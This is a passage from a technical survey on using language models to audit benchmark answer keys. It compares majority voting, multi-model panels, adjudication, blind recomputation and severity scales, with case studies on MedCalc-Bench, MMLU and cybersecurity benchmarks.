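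The prompt can also be a shared source of error. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models whether a response contained an error and varied the order of the two possible verdicts. On average, putting "error" first raised recall by 16 points with one wording of the question and by 27 with another. Runs that use the same prompt share any bias its wording creates, so voting among them cannot correct it.

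### Votes over different models

If different models misread different items, a vote among them could remove mistakes that repeated runs of one model cannot. This requires that the models' mistakes be largely unrelated and that most of the models be good enough to find the errors in the questions.

An experiment in *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the NTQR software documentation, met the first condition and failed the second. Three models from different companies checked 281 worked arithmetic solutions by PaLM 2, an older Google model, of which 237 were flawed. The checkers' mistakes were only weakly related. Based on the vote counts, the highest correlation between two checkers was about 0.12, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together.

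| | Flawed solutions flagged (of 237) | Sound solutions flagged (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 21 | 6 |
| Mistral model | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 211 | 23 |
| Majority of the three | 42 | 3 |

GPT-4-Turbo caught 89% of the flawed solutions, but the vote caught only 18% because the other two checkers rarely caught errors and outvoted it. If three checkers with these rates are independent, at least two of them should flag about 40 flawed solutions, close to the 42 observed. The vote also cut false flags from more than half of the sound solutions to 3 of 44. All three models are long out of date and NTQR did little to tune the prompts, so the rates themselves mean little today. The same arithmetic still applies whenever one critic is much better than the others at finding a particular kind of error.

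Kamoi and colleagues similarly found, using their benchmark ReaLMistake, that strong models of the time rarely flagged correct responses as wrong but missed most errors on some tasks. The benchmark contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and experts marked whether each one contains an error. The responses come from tasks that involve writing a maths problem to a specification, checking a claim against evidence or deciding whether a question can be answered.

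The first test was a vote over five samples from one model, a technique known as self-consistency. It used 50 cases from each task and three detectors. For GPT-4, the share of errors found changed as follows:

| Task | One output | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 65.5% | 75.9% |
| Checking claims | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Judging answerability | 14.3% | 10.7% |

The largest gain came where recall was already above one half, as the formula suggests, but even that gain was only weakly significant because there were so few cases. The other two detectors, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, also showed no consistent improvement. No form of voting could have fixed a detector that missed more than 80% of the errors.

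The second test pooled 12 verdicts from three open models, each run with four prompts. On all three tasks and for both sources of responses, the vote found fewer errors than the three models did on average. For claims that GPT-4 had checked, the models found 83%, 44% and 17% of the errors, and the vote found 28%. Voting did not consistently improve precision.

The 83% recall in that example belongs to Llama 2 70B, whose flags were no more accurate than random ones would have been. 62.4% of its flags were correct, in a set where 62.9% of all responses contained an error. Including a model like this in the ensemble adds noise to the vote, regardless of its recall.

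### How closely models' errors match

Today's models are far better, but their mistakes still overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label was treated as the correct answer.

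Kohli expressed the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The panel provides k independent votes if the judges' errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but only one if they always fail on the same items (φ = 1). The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges provide about 1.7, and adding more judges cannot raise the total above about 2.6.

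The formula can also describe repeated runs of one model. In the invented example where a tenth of the sound items mislead every run, the correlation between runs is about 0.64, and three runs provide about as much information as 1.3 independent votes.

The overlap greatly reduced the panel's accuracy. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted that the majority would be right on about 94% of the items. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, at least as far as human disagreement reveals them. The actual majority was right on 72.0%, while the best single judge reached 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Established methods that weight judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, even when given the correct answers.

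All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 91%. An audit that kept only the flags on which nine models agree could still contain a fair number of false ones.

These tasks differ from benchmark auditing because Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the majority label is sometimes doubtful. If several models give a defensible answer that most annotators did not choose, the method counts this as a shared error. That may exaggerate the overlap compared with questions that have a provable answer. However, Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes on a task of choosing the better of two responses, where the panel was right 93% of the time.

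Adding more models does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three collections of questions and obtained between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. When they instead compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among people, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human annotators. The effective-vote figures are the closer match for an audit of whether items are faulty, because they concern right and wrong verdicts.

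The choice of models matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, they found a panel with more varied errors and a majority vote that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models shared so many mistakes that a weaker one with different mistakes contributed more. To choose a panel this way, auditors need a sample of items whose errors they already know.

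### Three providers on the same labels

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) shows how agreement between companies affects a list of suspected errors. The paper examines HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. The human choice serves as the answer key. In one example, a user who has been drinking asks whether they can drive. The recorded choice suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected response recommends a bus or a taxi.

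The team first reduced the 8,552 test records to 450 suspicious ones by measuring how a model's confidence in each label changed when the model was first given a similar labelled record. An LLM arbitrator then compared each suspicious record with the similar record that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. The team repeated this step with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 and counted the errors the providers agreed on.

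| | Errors confirmed | How often three other models reject the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 191 | 73–83% |
| At least two providers | 118 | 79–91% |
| All three providers | 38 | 87–95% |

On the whole test set, the three other models rejected the recorded choice in 35% to 39% of cases. The rising percentages suggest that agreement between providers selects clearer errors. They don't prove it, because the arbitrators and the other models may share the same preferences, a possibility Song and colleagues acknowledge, and no humans relabelled the records.

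A vote can add findings that the first model missed. About 20 of the 118 errors were confirmed by the other two providers but not by Gemini. Even so, requiring two providers to agree removed many more findings from Gemini's list than it added.

Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to strictness, but strictness cannot explain all of it. Of the 448 pairs for which all three gave a verdict, Gemini flagged 38.4% as wrongly labeled, Llama 35.0% and Claude 25.2%. If the providers differed only in strictness, Gemini and Llama would flag every pair that Claude flags. All three would then flag the same 113 or so pairs, and any two providers would give the same verdict on at least 87% of all pairs.

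Any two providers agreed on only 60% to 68% of pairs. If their verdicts were unrelated but each provider kept its flag rate, two providers would agree on 53% to 57% of pairs, and all three would flag about 15 pairs by chance. The 38 unanimous errors lie between 15 and 113, though the counts are not exactly comparable because a pair can contain two wrong labels. The providers evidently disagreed a good deal about which labels were wrong as well as about how many.

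A vote over repeated runs of one model would have looked very different from a comparison of providers. When the team gave Gemini 99 pairs from the training set a second time, it repeated its verdict on 90, although some of this stability is artificial because the setting used minimises random variation. Still, three runs of Gemini would probably have left most of the 191 errors in place, and a reader might have taken that for strong confirmation. Comparing providers showed how many of the verdicts depended on the choice of model.

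A unanimous vote among three models excludes any error that one of them misses. If each model independently finds 70% of the errors, all three will agree on only 34%. The list of 38 unanimous errors is safer for deleting or relabelling records without human review, but the list of 118 or even 191 is more useful for deciding what people should look at.

### Judging disagreements instead of counting votes

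A majority vote counts verdicts without weighing the reasons behind them. If two runs reach the same verdict through a poor argument and the third reaches the opposite verdict through a good one, the poorly argued verdict wins. An alternative is to find where the arguments diverge and have a model judge which side is right.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that does this for groups of models answering the same question:

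1. It splits each model's reasoning into single steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, so that the solutions form a tree. They share a trunk as long as they agree and branch where they differ.
3. At each branching point, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It judges facts and arithmetic, logic, and whether each branch respects the conditions of the problem.
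4. If the auditor is confident, the system follows the branch it selects. Otherwise the system keeps several branches open and compares the complete solutions at the end.

The auditor also sees how many models support each branch, and an ordinary model tends to choose the branch with the most support. The team therefore trained the auditor on cases where only a minority of models was right.

Across four benchmarks and five ways of organising the group, AgentAuditor was on average 2.7 to 3.6 points more accurate than a majority vote. The gain comes from recoverable questions, where the majority is wrong but at least one model is right. A vote gets all of these wrong, while AgentAuditor got 65% of them right on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. It also overturned some correct majorities, about 3% on GSM8K and 8% on AMC. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor is more accurate overall as long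 as there is more than one recoverable question for every 24 that the majority gets right.

The models had at most eight billion parameters, and stronger models benefited less. In one comparison on GSM8K, the gain was between 3.3 and 4.1 points for the weakest model and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the strongest, which already scored above 92%. Yang and colleagues tested the system on answering questions, so the results may not carry over to finding errors in benchmark items.

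The CombiGraph-Vis audit could still use an adjudicator with little change. Its aggregator already checks the evidence for each claim, but the vote discards a finding that only one run supports, even if the evidence is sound. An adjudicator would examine such findings on their merits. In the item about subsets, one run flagged the fraction 6/2, and the vote discarded the finding. An adjudicator that did the arithmetic could keep it, but it would have to be allowed to check the mathematics, which the critics are not allowed to do.

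This would require more judgements, since every finding raised by only one run needs one, and most of those findings may be false. It would also not correct the misleading items, because when all three runs raise the same false alarm or overlook the same error, there is no disagreement to judge.

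## Testing the answer key by solving the question again

Voting and adjudication can't recover an error that every critic misses, such as the omission of the empty set from the official solution to the subsets item. A model that counts the subsets itself gets 22, but the recorded answer is 21. In blind recomputation, models solve each item without seeing its answer key so that such contradictions can be found.

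### How the vote over answers works

Most such audits follow the same steps:

1. Several models, or several runs of one model, receive the question with any choices and images, but not the answer key or the reference solution.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. If enough of the answers match, the shared answer becomes the consensus. Otherwise the audit has no verdict on the item.
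4. The program flags the item if the consensus differs from the key.

Ordinary code can do the counting, because two identical letters or numbers, unlike two differently worded complaints, need no interpretation.

Agreement is stronger evidence when more answers are possible. If five runs of a long calculation all return 17.42, they are almost certainly either all correct or all wrong because of the same mistake, since five unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same number. On a yes/no question, two solvers that are both wrong always give the same answer, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

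This kind of audit can flag an item without identifying what is wrong with it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a study of questions about terms that a document defines for itself, compared 27 items with their source texts. Most were suspects, and ten were controls. The source supported the key in ten cases, three were borderline, and the other 14 items were invalid or lacked the text needed to answer them. One depended on a redacted exhibit, and another had only the placeholders A, B, C and D as its options. Replacing the key with the models' answer would not fix items like these, because both answers would be arbitrary.

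### Why the solver must not see the key

A language model writes its response piece by piece, and everything in the prompt influences what comes next. If the prompt contains the number 21, a derivation that ends in 21 becomes more likely, and the model may leave out the empty set to reach that number. Psychologists call the same tendency in people anchoring. According to the literature review in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), language models tend to adopt answers they are shown, and small models do so most readily.

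In an audit, anchoring biases the verdict towards the answer being tested, so it causes missed errors but rarely false alarms. Voting does not correct this bias, because every run is given the same key. A reference solution probably anchors a model even more strongly, since it supplies an argument as well as a number.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the question, the choices and the key, but required it to choose its own answer before rating the key. This is a weaker safeguard than hiding the key, because the model can see the key while choosing its answer. But it meant the model could report that the key was outdated or that another choice was equally defensible, which comparing answers alone cannot show.

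### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a written case history. Its 1,047 test items cover 55 scores. Language models helped produce the answer keys. GPT-3.5 matched patients to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from the text, and scripts did the calculation. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the key.

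Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited these keys in three stages. In the first, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a critic. They gave it the case, the question, the key and a record of how the makers had derived the key, and let it search the web for scoring rules. They instructed it to flag an item only if it could name a clinically meaningful inconsistency. They ran it five times on every item, and it flagged 279 items (26.6%) in at least four of the five runs. The flags covered 40 of the 55 scores. A physician on the team picked seven of the flags from their own specialty and agreed with all seven.

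The flagged items showed three kinds of error. GPT-4 had extracted wrong values, in one case apparently mistaking haemoglobin for albumin. Some scripts applied the wrong rule, including a Glasgow Coma Scale script that counted a value twice. Other questions did not fit the patient, such as one that asked for a sodium correction for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low.

In the second stage, the same model solved each item five times, given only the case and the question. It had web search and a tool for running code, and it could answer "N/A" if the score was impossible to compute. The team accepted a new label if four runs agreed to two decimal places, or if three agreed and another came close. This gave high-confidence labels for 887 items and left 160 without a verdict.

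Of the 887 new labels, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were "N/A". These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum because it counts none of the 160 undecided items as wrong, and those were probably the hardest. But the figure also counts the original label as wrong whenever the two differ, so the true share could be lower.

The two stages reached nearly the same total, which Ye and colleagues present as a consistency check, not a validation. The totals can match even when the items differ, and both stages used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The match also doesn't rule out anchoring in the first stage, because the stages differed in more than whether the key was visible. The critic also had stricter instructions and different information.

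In the third stage, three physicians recomputed 50 scores without seeing either label, one physician per item. The team drew these items from those with the largest disagreement and treated any "N/A" as the largest possible disagreement.

| Agreement with the physicians on 50 items | Items | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | 37 | 74% | 60–84% |
| Original labels | 10 | 20% | 11–33% |

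The team chose items on which at least one label had to be wrong, so the 20% does not describe MedCalc-Bench as a whole. The comparison does show that where the two labels were far apart, the new one was usually better, though it was still wrong, or at least different from the physician's, in about a quarter of cases. If the original labels were wrong in 80% of all 286 disagreements, about 229 of them would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. This is a rough guess, because the error rate may differ where the two labels are closer together.

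Ye and colleagues then scored four leading models of early 2026 on the 887 items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% under the original keys and 16 to 23 points higher under the corrected ones. Much of this gain must be real, given the physicians' verdicts. However, most of the corrected labels came from Gemini alone, so a model that shares one of Gemini's mistakes gets credit for it.

The keys also matter when developers use a benchmark for training. The team trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, changing only whether the reward was based on the original or the new labels. On the 50 items with physicians' answers, the copy trained with the new labels scored 51.9% and the other scored 38.4%. This is useful evidence about the labels because both copies were graded against the physicians' answers, not Gemini's.

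The audit's weakness, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the runs share one model and one style of prompt, so the vote cannot catch a scoring rule that Gemini consistently misreads. Such consistent mistakes are common. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), 12 models each answered a set of questions presented in eight different ways. Depending on the model, they gave the same wrong answer all eight times on between 12.1% and 27.0% of the questions.

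### Twelve models on MMLU and ten on cybersecurity

Audits that use different models should suffer less from this problem, but two such audits from 2026 had very different results. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and published a preprint on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. One of these questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall, but all the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

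Gema and colleagues had already corrected the keys of 34 of these questions through expert re-annotation. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts preferred an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

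Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used ten models to examine eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which a majority of the models disagreed with the answer key. An automated verifier that looks up sources then checked 998 of these questions. It confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 (23.8%) and classified 653 (65.4%) as false positives. The other 107 fell into neither group.

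| | MMLU | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,406 | 48,662 in eight benchmarks |
| Models | Four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Two proprietary, four open-weight, four specialised in cybersecurity |
| Rule for a flag | All 12 give the same answer, and it is not the key | The majority disagrees with the key |
| Flags | 69 | 1,140 |
| Wrong keys | 63 | 238 of 998 checked |
| Checked by | Experts and the two researchers | An automated verifier |

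Even if all six unresolved MMLU keys are sound, 91% of the flags were correct. In the cybersecurity audit, only 35% of the flags would be correct even if all 107 unresolved cases turned out to be wrong keys. Berriche and colleagues stress that 23.8% is the precision of their flags, not the benchmarks' error rate.

### Why the precision differed so much

The most obvious difference is the threshold. A majority of ten can form even if four models agree with the key, while a single dissenter clears an MMLU question. Other audits suggest how much the threshold matters. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers with the key of MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. Its consensus rules flagged 23.9% of the items at some level of agreement, but only 8.9% when every usable answer had to match. In *From Small to Large*, all 12 models missed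 107 medical questions, and at least eight chose the same wrong option on 94 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and a follow-up review upheld a flag on 59 of the 94, or 63%, which is between the rates in the other two audits. No clinician had yet checked those flags.

The models differed too. The ten that voted in the cybersecurity audit included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three models with only about eight billion parameters. A majority could therefore disagree with the key even if the two proprietary models both agreed with it. Technical faults can add to the disagreement. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark's settings cut off a Qwen model before it answered, which lowered its score by 85.9 points. Auditors who reuse recorded answers have to rule out such faults before counting votes.

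Even with strict thresholds and strong models, a flagged question may not contain an error, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites a study of 71 models which found that when two models both failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for pairs of accurate models, and both conditions apply to the panel on MMLU. Among the models tested on MMStar, the figure was 64% to 74%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

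The MMLU audit probably raised few false alarms because today's leading models rarely get a sound MMLU question wrong, so they rarely all get the same one wrong. At most six sound questions out of more than 5,000 drew a unanimous wrong answer. Unanimous wrong answers are far more common on harder material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. The unanimous answer differed from the key on 13.4% of these questions in MedQA and 79.0% in MedXpertQA, which is written for experts. That 79.0% amounts to about 23% of all MedXpertQA questions, so an audit that flagged them all could be precise only if nearly a quarter of the benchmark's keys were wrong.

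*Unanimously Wrong* counts all of those cases as mistakes by the models, while Yue and Vance treat such cases as evidence against the key. Which reading is more plausible depends on how often models share a mistake compared with how often keys are wrong. Suppose unanimous votes expose 24 of the 60 wrong keys in the invented benchmark of 1,000 items. If the models share a mistake on 0.2% of the 940 sound items, they add about two false flags, and precision is 92%. If they share a mistake on 5%, they add 47 false flags, and precision falls to 34%.

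Cybersecurity questions are also difficult to check this way because their answers often depend on catalogues of vulnerabilities and attack techniques that change over time. Models trained on an older version of a catalogue could all give the same outdated answer. Or the models could give the current answer while the key is outdated.

Open-ended answers can raise precision because they leave more room for a bad key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked at VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, and called an official answer disputed if at most three of ten annotators had given it. This was true of 13% of all questions, but of 53% of the questions that every model failed. One official answer was "dissecting worm", while the models gave answers like "examining specimen". Shared failure was very weak evidence of a bad key for yes/no questions. Only about 1% of those that every model failed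 had a disputed answer, even under a looser definition.

Finally, people judged which flags were correct for MMLU, while an automated system judged the cybersecurity flags. The system's mistakes could have moved the 23.8% in either direction. No one has varied the threshold, the models, the subject and the judge one at a time, so how much of the gap each explains is unknown.

Disputes over the hardest questions may have no clear winner. In *Theoria* (2026), a system for verifying informal proofs and arguments certified nine answers that contradicted the key of Humanity's Last Exam. A panel of four AI judges consistently favored the certified answer in two cases and the key in one, while the other six remained ambiguous. Because automated auditors flag too many problems, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026)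 used consensus review only to identify suspected errors. An expert then decided whether to repair, regenerate or remove each problem.

### Confidence and patterns of scores

Counting votes ignores how sure each model is. In an earlier paper, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used that information to check labels in four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark for judging whether a text is consistent with a source. They gave each item to GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with four different prompts and averaged the probabilities that the models assigned to "consistent" and "inconsistent". In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text was "She is the nominee in 2016". This was labeled inconsistent in the dataset, but the ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and experts agreed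 that the text was consistent.

| Dataset | Ensemble disagrees with the label | Label is wrong | Precision of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two, because experts checked only the disagreements. Precision rose with the ensemble's confidence. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident in the other label, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time. The models are long out of date, but auditors can still use confidence to decide which flags people should read first.

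Truong and colleagues instead use only a table of which models got which questions right according to the key, without comparing the models' answers with each other. If the questions all measure roughly the same ability, models with high total scores should do better on each question than models with low scores. A wrong key reverses this pattern because it marks the strong models' correct answers wrong and credits weaker models that happen to give the keyed answer.

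For example, six models have total scores of 90, 85, 80, 60, 55 and 50. On a yes/no question, the first three and the fifth give the true answer. With a correct key, the correlation between success on this question and total score is +0.68. If the key is reversed, every success becomes a failure and every failure a success, so the correlation is −0.68. A program can flag the question from the negative correlation, without a model reviewing it.

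Besides this item–total correlation, the method uses two statistics that measure whether the models that succeed on one question also tend to succeed on another. Under the method's assumptions, none of the three should be negative for a sound question. Stanford AI Lab reports a test on GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 questions as invalid. All three statistics found these questions faster than simpler measures, such as how much the models' results varied. But the number each found soon levelled off, and they found different questions, so none uncovered all 88. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were flawed.

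These statistics need some variation in the results. If every model fails a question, its column in the table contains only zeros and has no correlation with anything. All 12 models failed all 69 of the disputed MMLU questions, so a correlation over those models would have missed every one. But the statistics can expose a wrong key when the models are split, which a unanimity rule would miss. The LLM judge that reads sample answers can catch some of the remaining errors. With OpenAI's o1 as the judge, 98% of the flags on the first 100 GSM8K questions were correct, though nearly all the errors there were grading faults like the rejected "$7.00".

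### Errors that raise no flag

Solving the question again doesn't reveal an error in the key if the models give the same wrong answer. This can happen because the question invites a common mistake, such as forgetting the empty set, or because the models learned the benchmark's answers in training. It can also happen when the models and the key's author rely on the same faulty source.

The MMLU audit suggests how many errors a consensus rule can miss. Gema and colleagues' reviewers had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions. All 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of these, so the rule missed 51 known errors and its recall was 40%. Including the 29 newly found errors would raise recall to 55% (63 of 114), but that overstates it, because those 29 were found only through the models' disagreement.

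A single dissenting model prevents a flag, so the models may not have all shared the key's error in those 51 cases. If each of 12 models independently gave the right answer on 93% of the questions with wrong keys, all 12 would do so on only 42% of them. Requiring only ten of the 12 to agree would catch some of the missed errors but produce more false flags. No threshold can catch an error that most of the models share with the key.

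To measure that remainder, someone has to check items on which the models and the key agree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) did the equivalent for four systems that search company filings for financial thresholds in loan agreements. Separate LLM readers checked 220 filings in which all four systems had found nothing, and found a threshold in 16. The study estimated from this that, of the filings that contain a threshold, about one in eight are missed by all four systems. None of the 16 was a clause that the systems had received as input but overlooked, so repeating the same search would probably not have helped.

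Models that agree on a wrong answer are more likely to abandon it when given new information than when asked to think again. *Unanimously Wrong* tested both approaches on 746 unanimous medical answers. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of them. When the models also received retrieved evidence against their answer, they abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

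### Why correcting only the failures raises scores

An audit that looks for wrong keys only where models fail biases scores upward. It finds wrong keys that lowered the models' scores but misses those that raised them. In the invented benchmark, suppose a model gives the true answer on 846 of the 940 sound items and on 45 of the 60 items with wrong keys. On ten of those 60 it makes the same mistake as the key, and on the other five it gives a different wrong answer. Reviewers then check every item marked as a failure and correct every wrong key they find.

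| The model's answer | Items | Points, original keys | Points after checking failures | Points, all keys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key, right answer | 846 | 846 | 846 | 846 |
| Sound key, wrong answer | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong key, true answer | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong key, same mistake as the key | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong key, another wrong answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 856 | 901 | 891 |

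The original score of 85.6% was 3.5 percentage points too low. The corrected score of 90.1% is closer, but it is one percentage point too high because it still includes ten items for which the model got undeserved credit. Reviewers' mistakes can also raise the score. If they wrongly accept the model's answer on five of the 94 sound items it failed, the score rises to 90.6%. No opposite mistake can lower it, because they never review the items the model passed.

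Published corrections often take this form. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, checked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions, enough to raise a model's score on them by eight points. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever their ensemble agreed with it, so the ensemble's score could only rise. This affects how to interpret their finding that models may perform up to 15% better than reported.

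*From Small to Large* did check some questions that the models had solved. Its auditor reviewed a shuffled set of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, the 107 that all 12 models missed, and a random 60 that all 12 had solved. It flagged none of the 60, but with a sample that small, up to about 5% of the solved questions could still be flawed, and a model auditor may share the mistakes that the sample is supposed to reveal. Removing the 125 questions with confirmed flags raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

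One-sided correction can also favour some models over others. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues, and some puzzles turned out to have several valid answers. The team first reviewed the answers marked wrong for only a few models, then realised that this was unfair to the rest, whose valid alternatives still counted as mistakes. The team could not feasibly review all 18,866 different answers marked wrong, so it also checked every one that occurred at least six times and rescored all the models. That removes most of the advantage, but a model is still more likely to lose the point for a correct answer if few others gave it.

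## How errors are graded by severity

Critics can flag a question for anything from a misplaced comma to a wrong answer key, so many audits also score each error's severity, or how much it damages the question. In practice, these scores often also reflect how confident the critic is or how hard the error is to fix, so very different problems can get the same score.

### The five levels in CombiGraph-Vis

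The appendix of *CombiGraph-Vis* defines five levels and gives examples for each:

| Score | Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No issues | Clear and correct text | A slip in punctuation or spacing |
| 2 | Minor | Small flaws that leave the interpretation unchanged | C(n, k) in place of the usual binomial symbol |
| 3 | Moderate | Several minor flaws, or one ambiguity that a reader can resolve | A variable whose range the reader must infer |
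| 4 | Major | A contradiction, missing crucial data or a step that invalidates the solution | A false identity in the solution |
| 5 | Critical | Fatal or pervasive problems | An unreadable figure that the question needs, or an answer that contradicts the solution |

In the subsets item from the earlier sections, the solution gives the answer as 22, but the database stores 32. By this definition the item is a critical failure, even though changing one digit fixes it.

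### Several scales under the same numbers

The critics do not use these definitions. Each prompt has its own wording for the scores 1 to 5, and so does the aggregator's.

| Score | Typo critic | Logic critic | Final-answer critic | Aggregator, for the whole item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear text | No credible sign of a mismatch | Answers agree | Clear and correct |
| 2 | Small flaws, meaning intact | Minor or doubtful inconsistencies | Answers probably agree | One or two small problems |
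| 3 | Several flaws, meaning mostly intact | One credible sign | Partial mismatch | Several problems with clarity, or one significant issue |
| 4 | Errors that probably change the meaning | Two credible signs | Clear mismatch | Several significant contradictions |
| 5 | Pervasive errors, text unusable | Several strong signs, or a statement that the problem was changed | Answer and solution contradict each other | Pervasive issues, or one fatal flaw |

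The typo critic mostly grades how much damage a typo does. The logic critic grades how strong the evidence is that a solution belongs to another problem. It must also give a 5 if the solution explicitly states that the organisers changed the problem, even if the item already contains the corrected version and needs no repair. For the final-answer critic, a score of 2 indicates doubt, and scores of 4 and 5 mean almost the same thing.

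The scores are therefore hard to compare, even for a single error, and averaging them would not produce a meaningful number. When "at least" replaces "at most" in the subsets item, the typo critic should give a 4, because the meaning changes. The logic critic could give a 2 or a 3, because its scoring instructions conflict. If this is the item's only error, the aggregator could call it one significant issue and give a 3.

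The aggregator assigns a new score to each finding that survives the vote and another to the whole item, with no rule for converting the critics' scores. The item's score must reflect the number, breadth and severity of the findings rather than simply match the highest score. Several small problems that make a text hard to read can therefore receive the same 3 as one significant error.

### How the scores behaved

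In the handful of reports that the team checked, they were surprised to find minor typos in items graded "major" and, often, a single correctable error in items graded "critical". *CombiGraph-Vis* does not give the number of cases or the distribution of scores, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

The prompts may explain part of this apparent inflation. The typo critic is allowed to report only errors that change the meaning, and these start at about 4 on its scale, so even a one-character typo can deserve a 4. Similarly, a wrong digit in the answer key is a single correctable error, but the appendix gives it as an example of a critical failure. In such cases the score accurately reflects the damage, and the error looks minor only because it is easy to fix. If the typos did not change the meaning, the scores were too high. The paper does not say whether the typos the team found changed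 the meaning.

Because the team sent every item that scored above 1 to the second phase, the five-level scale became a yes-or-no filter. The aggregator already returned a yes-or-no field for whether it had found an issue, so the score added little to the decision.

However, a higher cut-off would have been risky. The typo and logic critics must give at most a 2 when they are unsure, so removing the 2s would tend to remove doubtful findings, including those about fatal errors, along with harmless ones.

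### Critical, major and minor in the second phase

The second phase grades the errors again as critical, major or minor, with a separate confidence tag of high, medium or low. The prompt bases severity on an error's impact but does not define the three grades. Each item has three reports, and the merging stage keeps the highest severity listed for each issue in any report.

Taking the highest of three grades pushes severity ratings upwards. If each grade independently has a 20% chance of being too high, the highest will be too high 49% of the time, compared with 10% for the middle one.

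A severity grade can easily understate the harm an error does. An example in the prompt rates a binomial coefficient that became a fraction as major, and answer choices listed as "11, 10, 7" instead of "7, 10, 11" as minor. But if the three numbers are separate options and the answer key stores only the position of the correct one, a key that points to the first option now wrongly gives 11 instead of 7.

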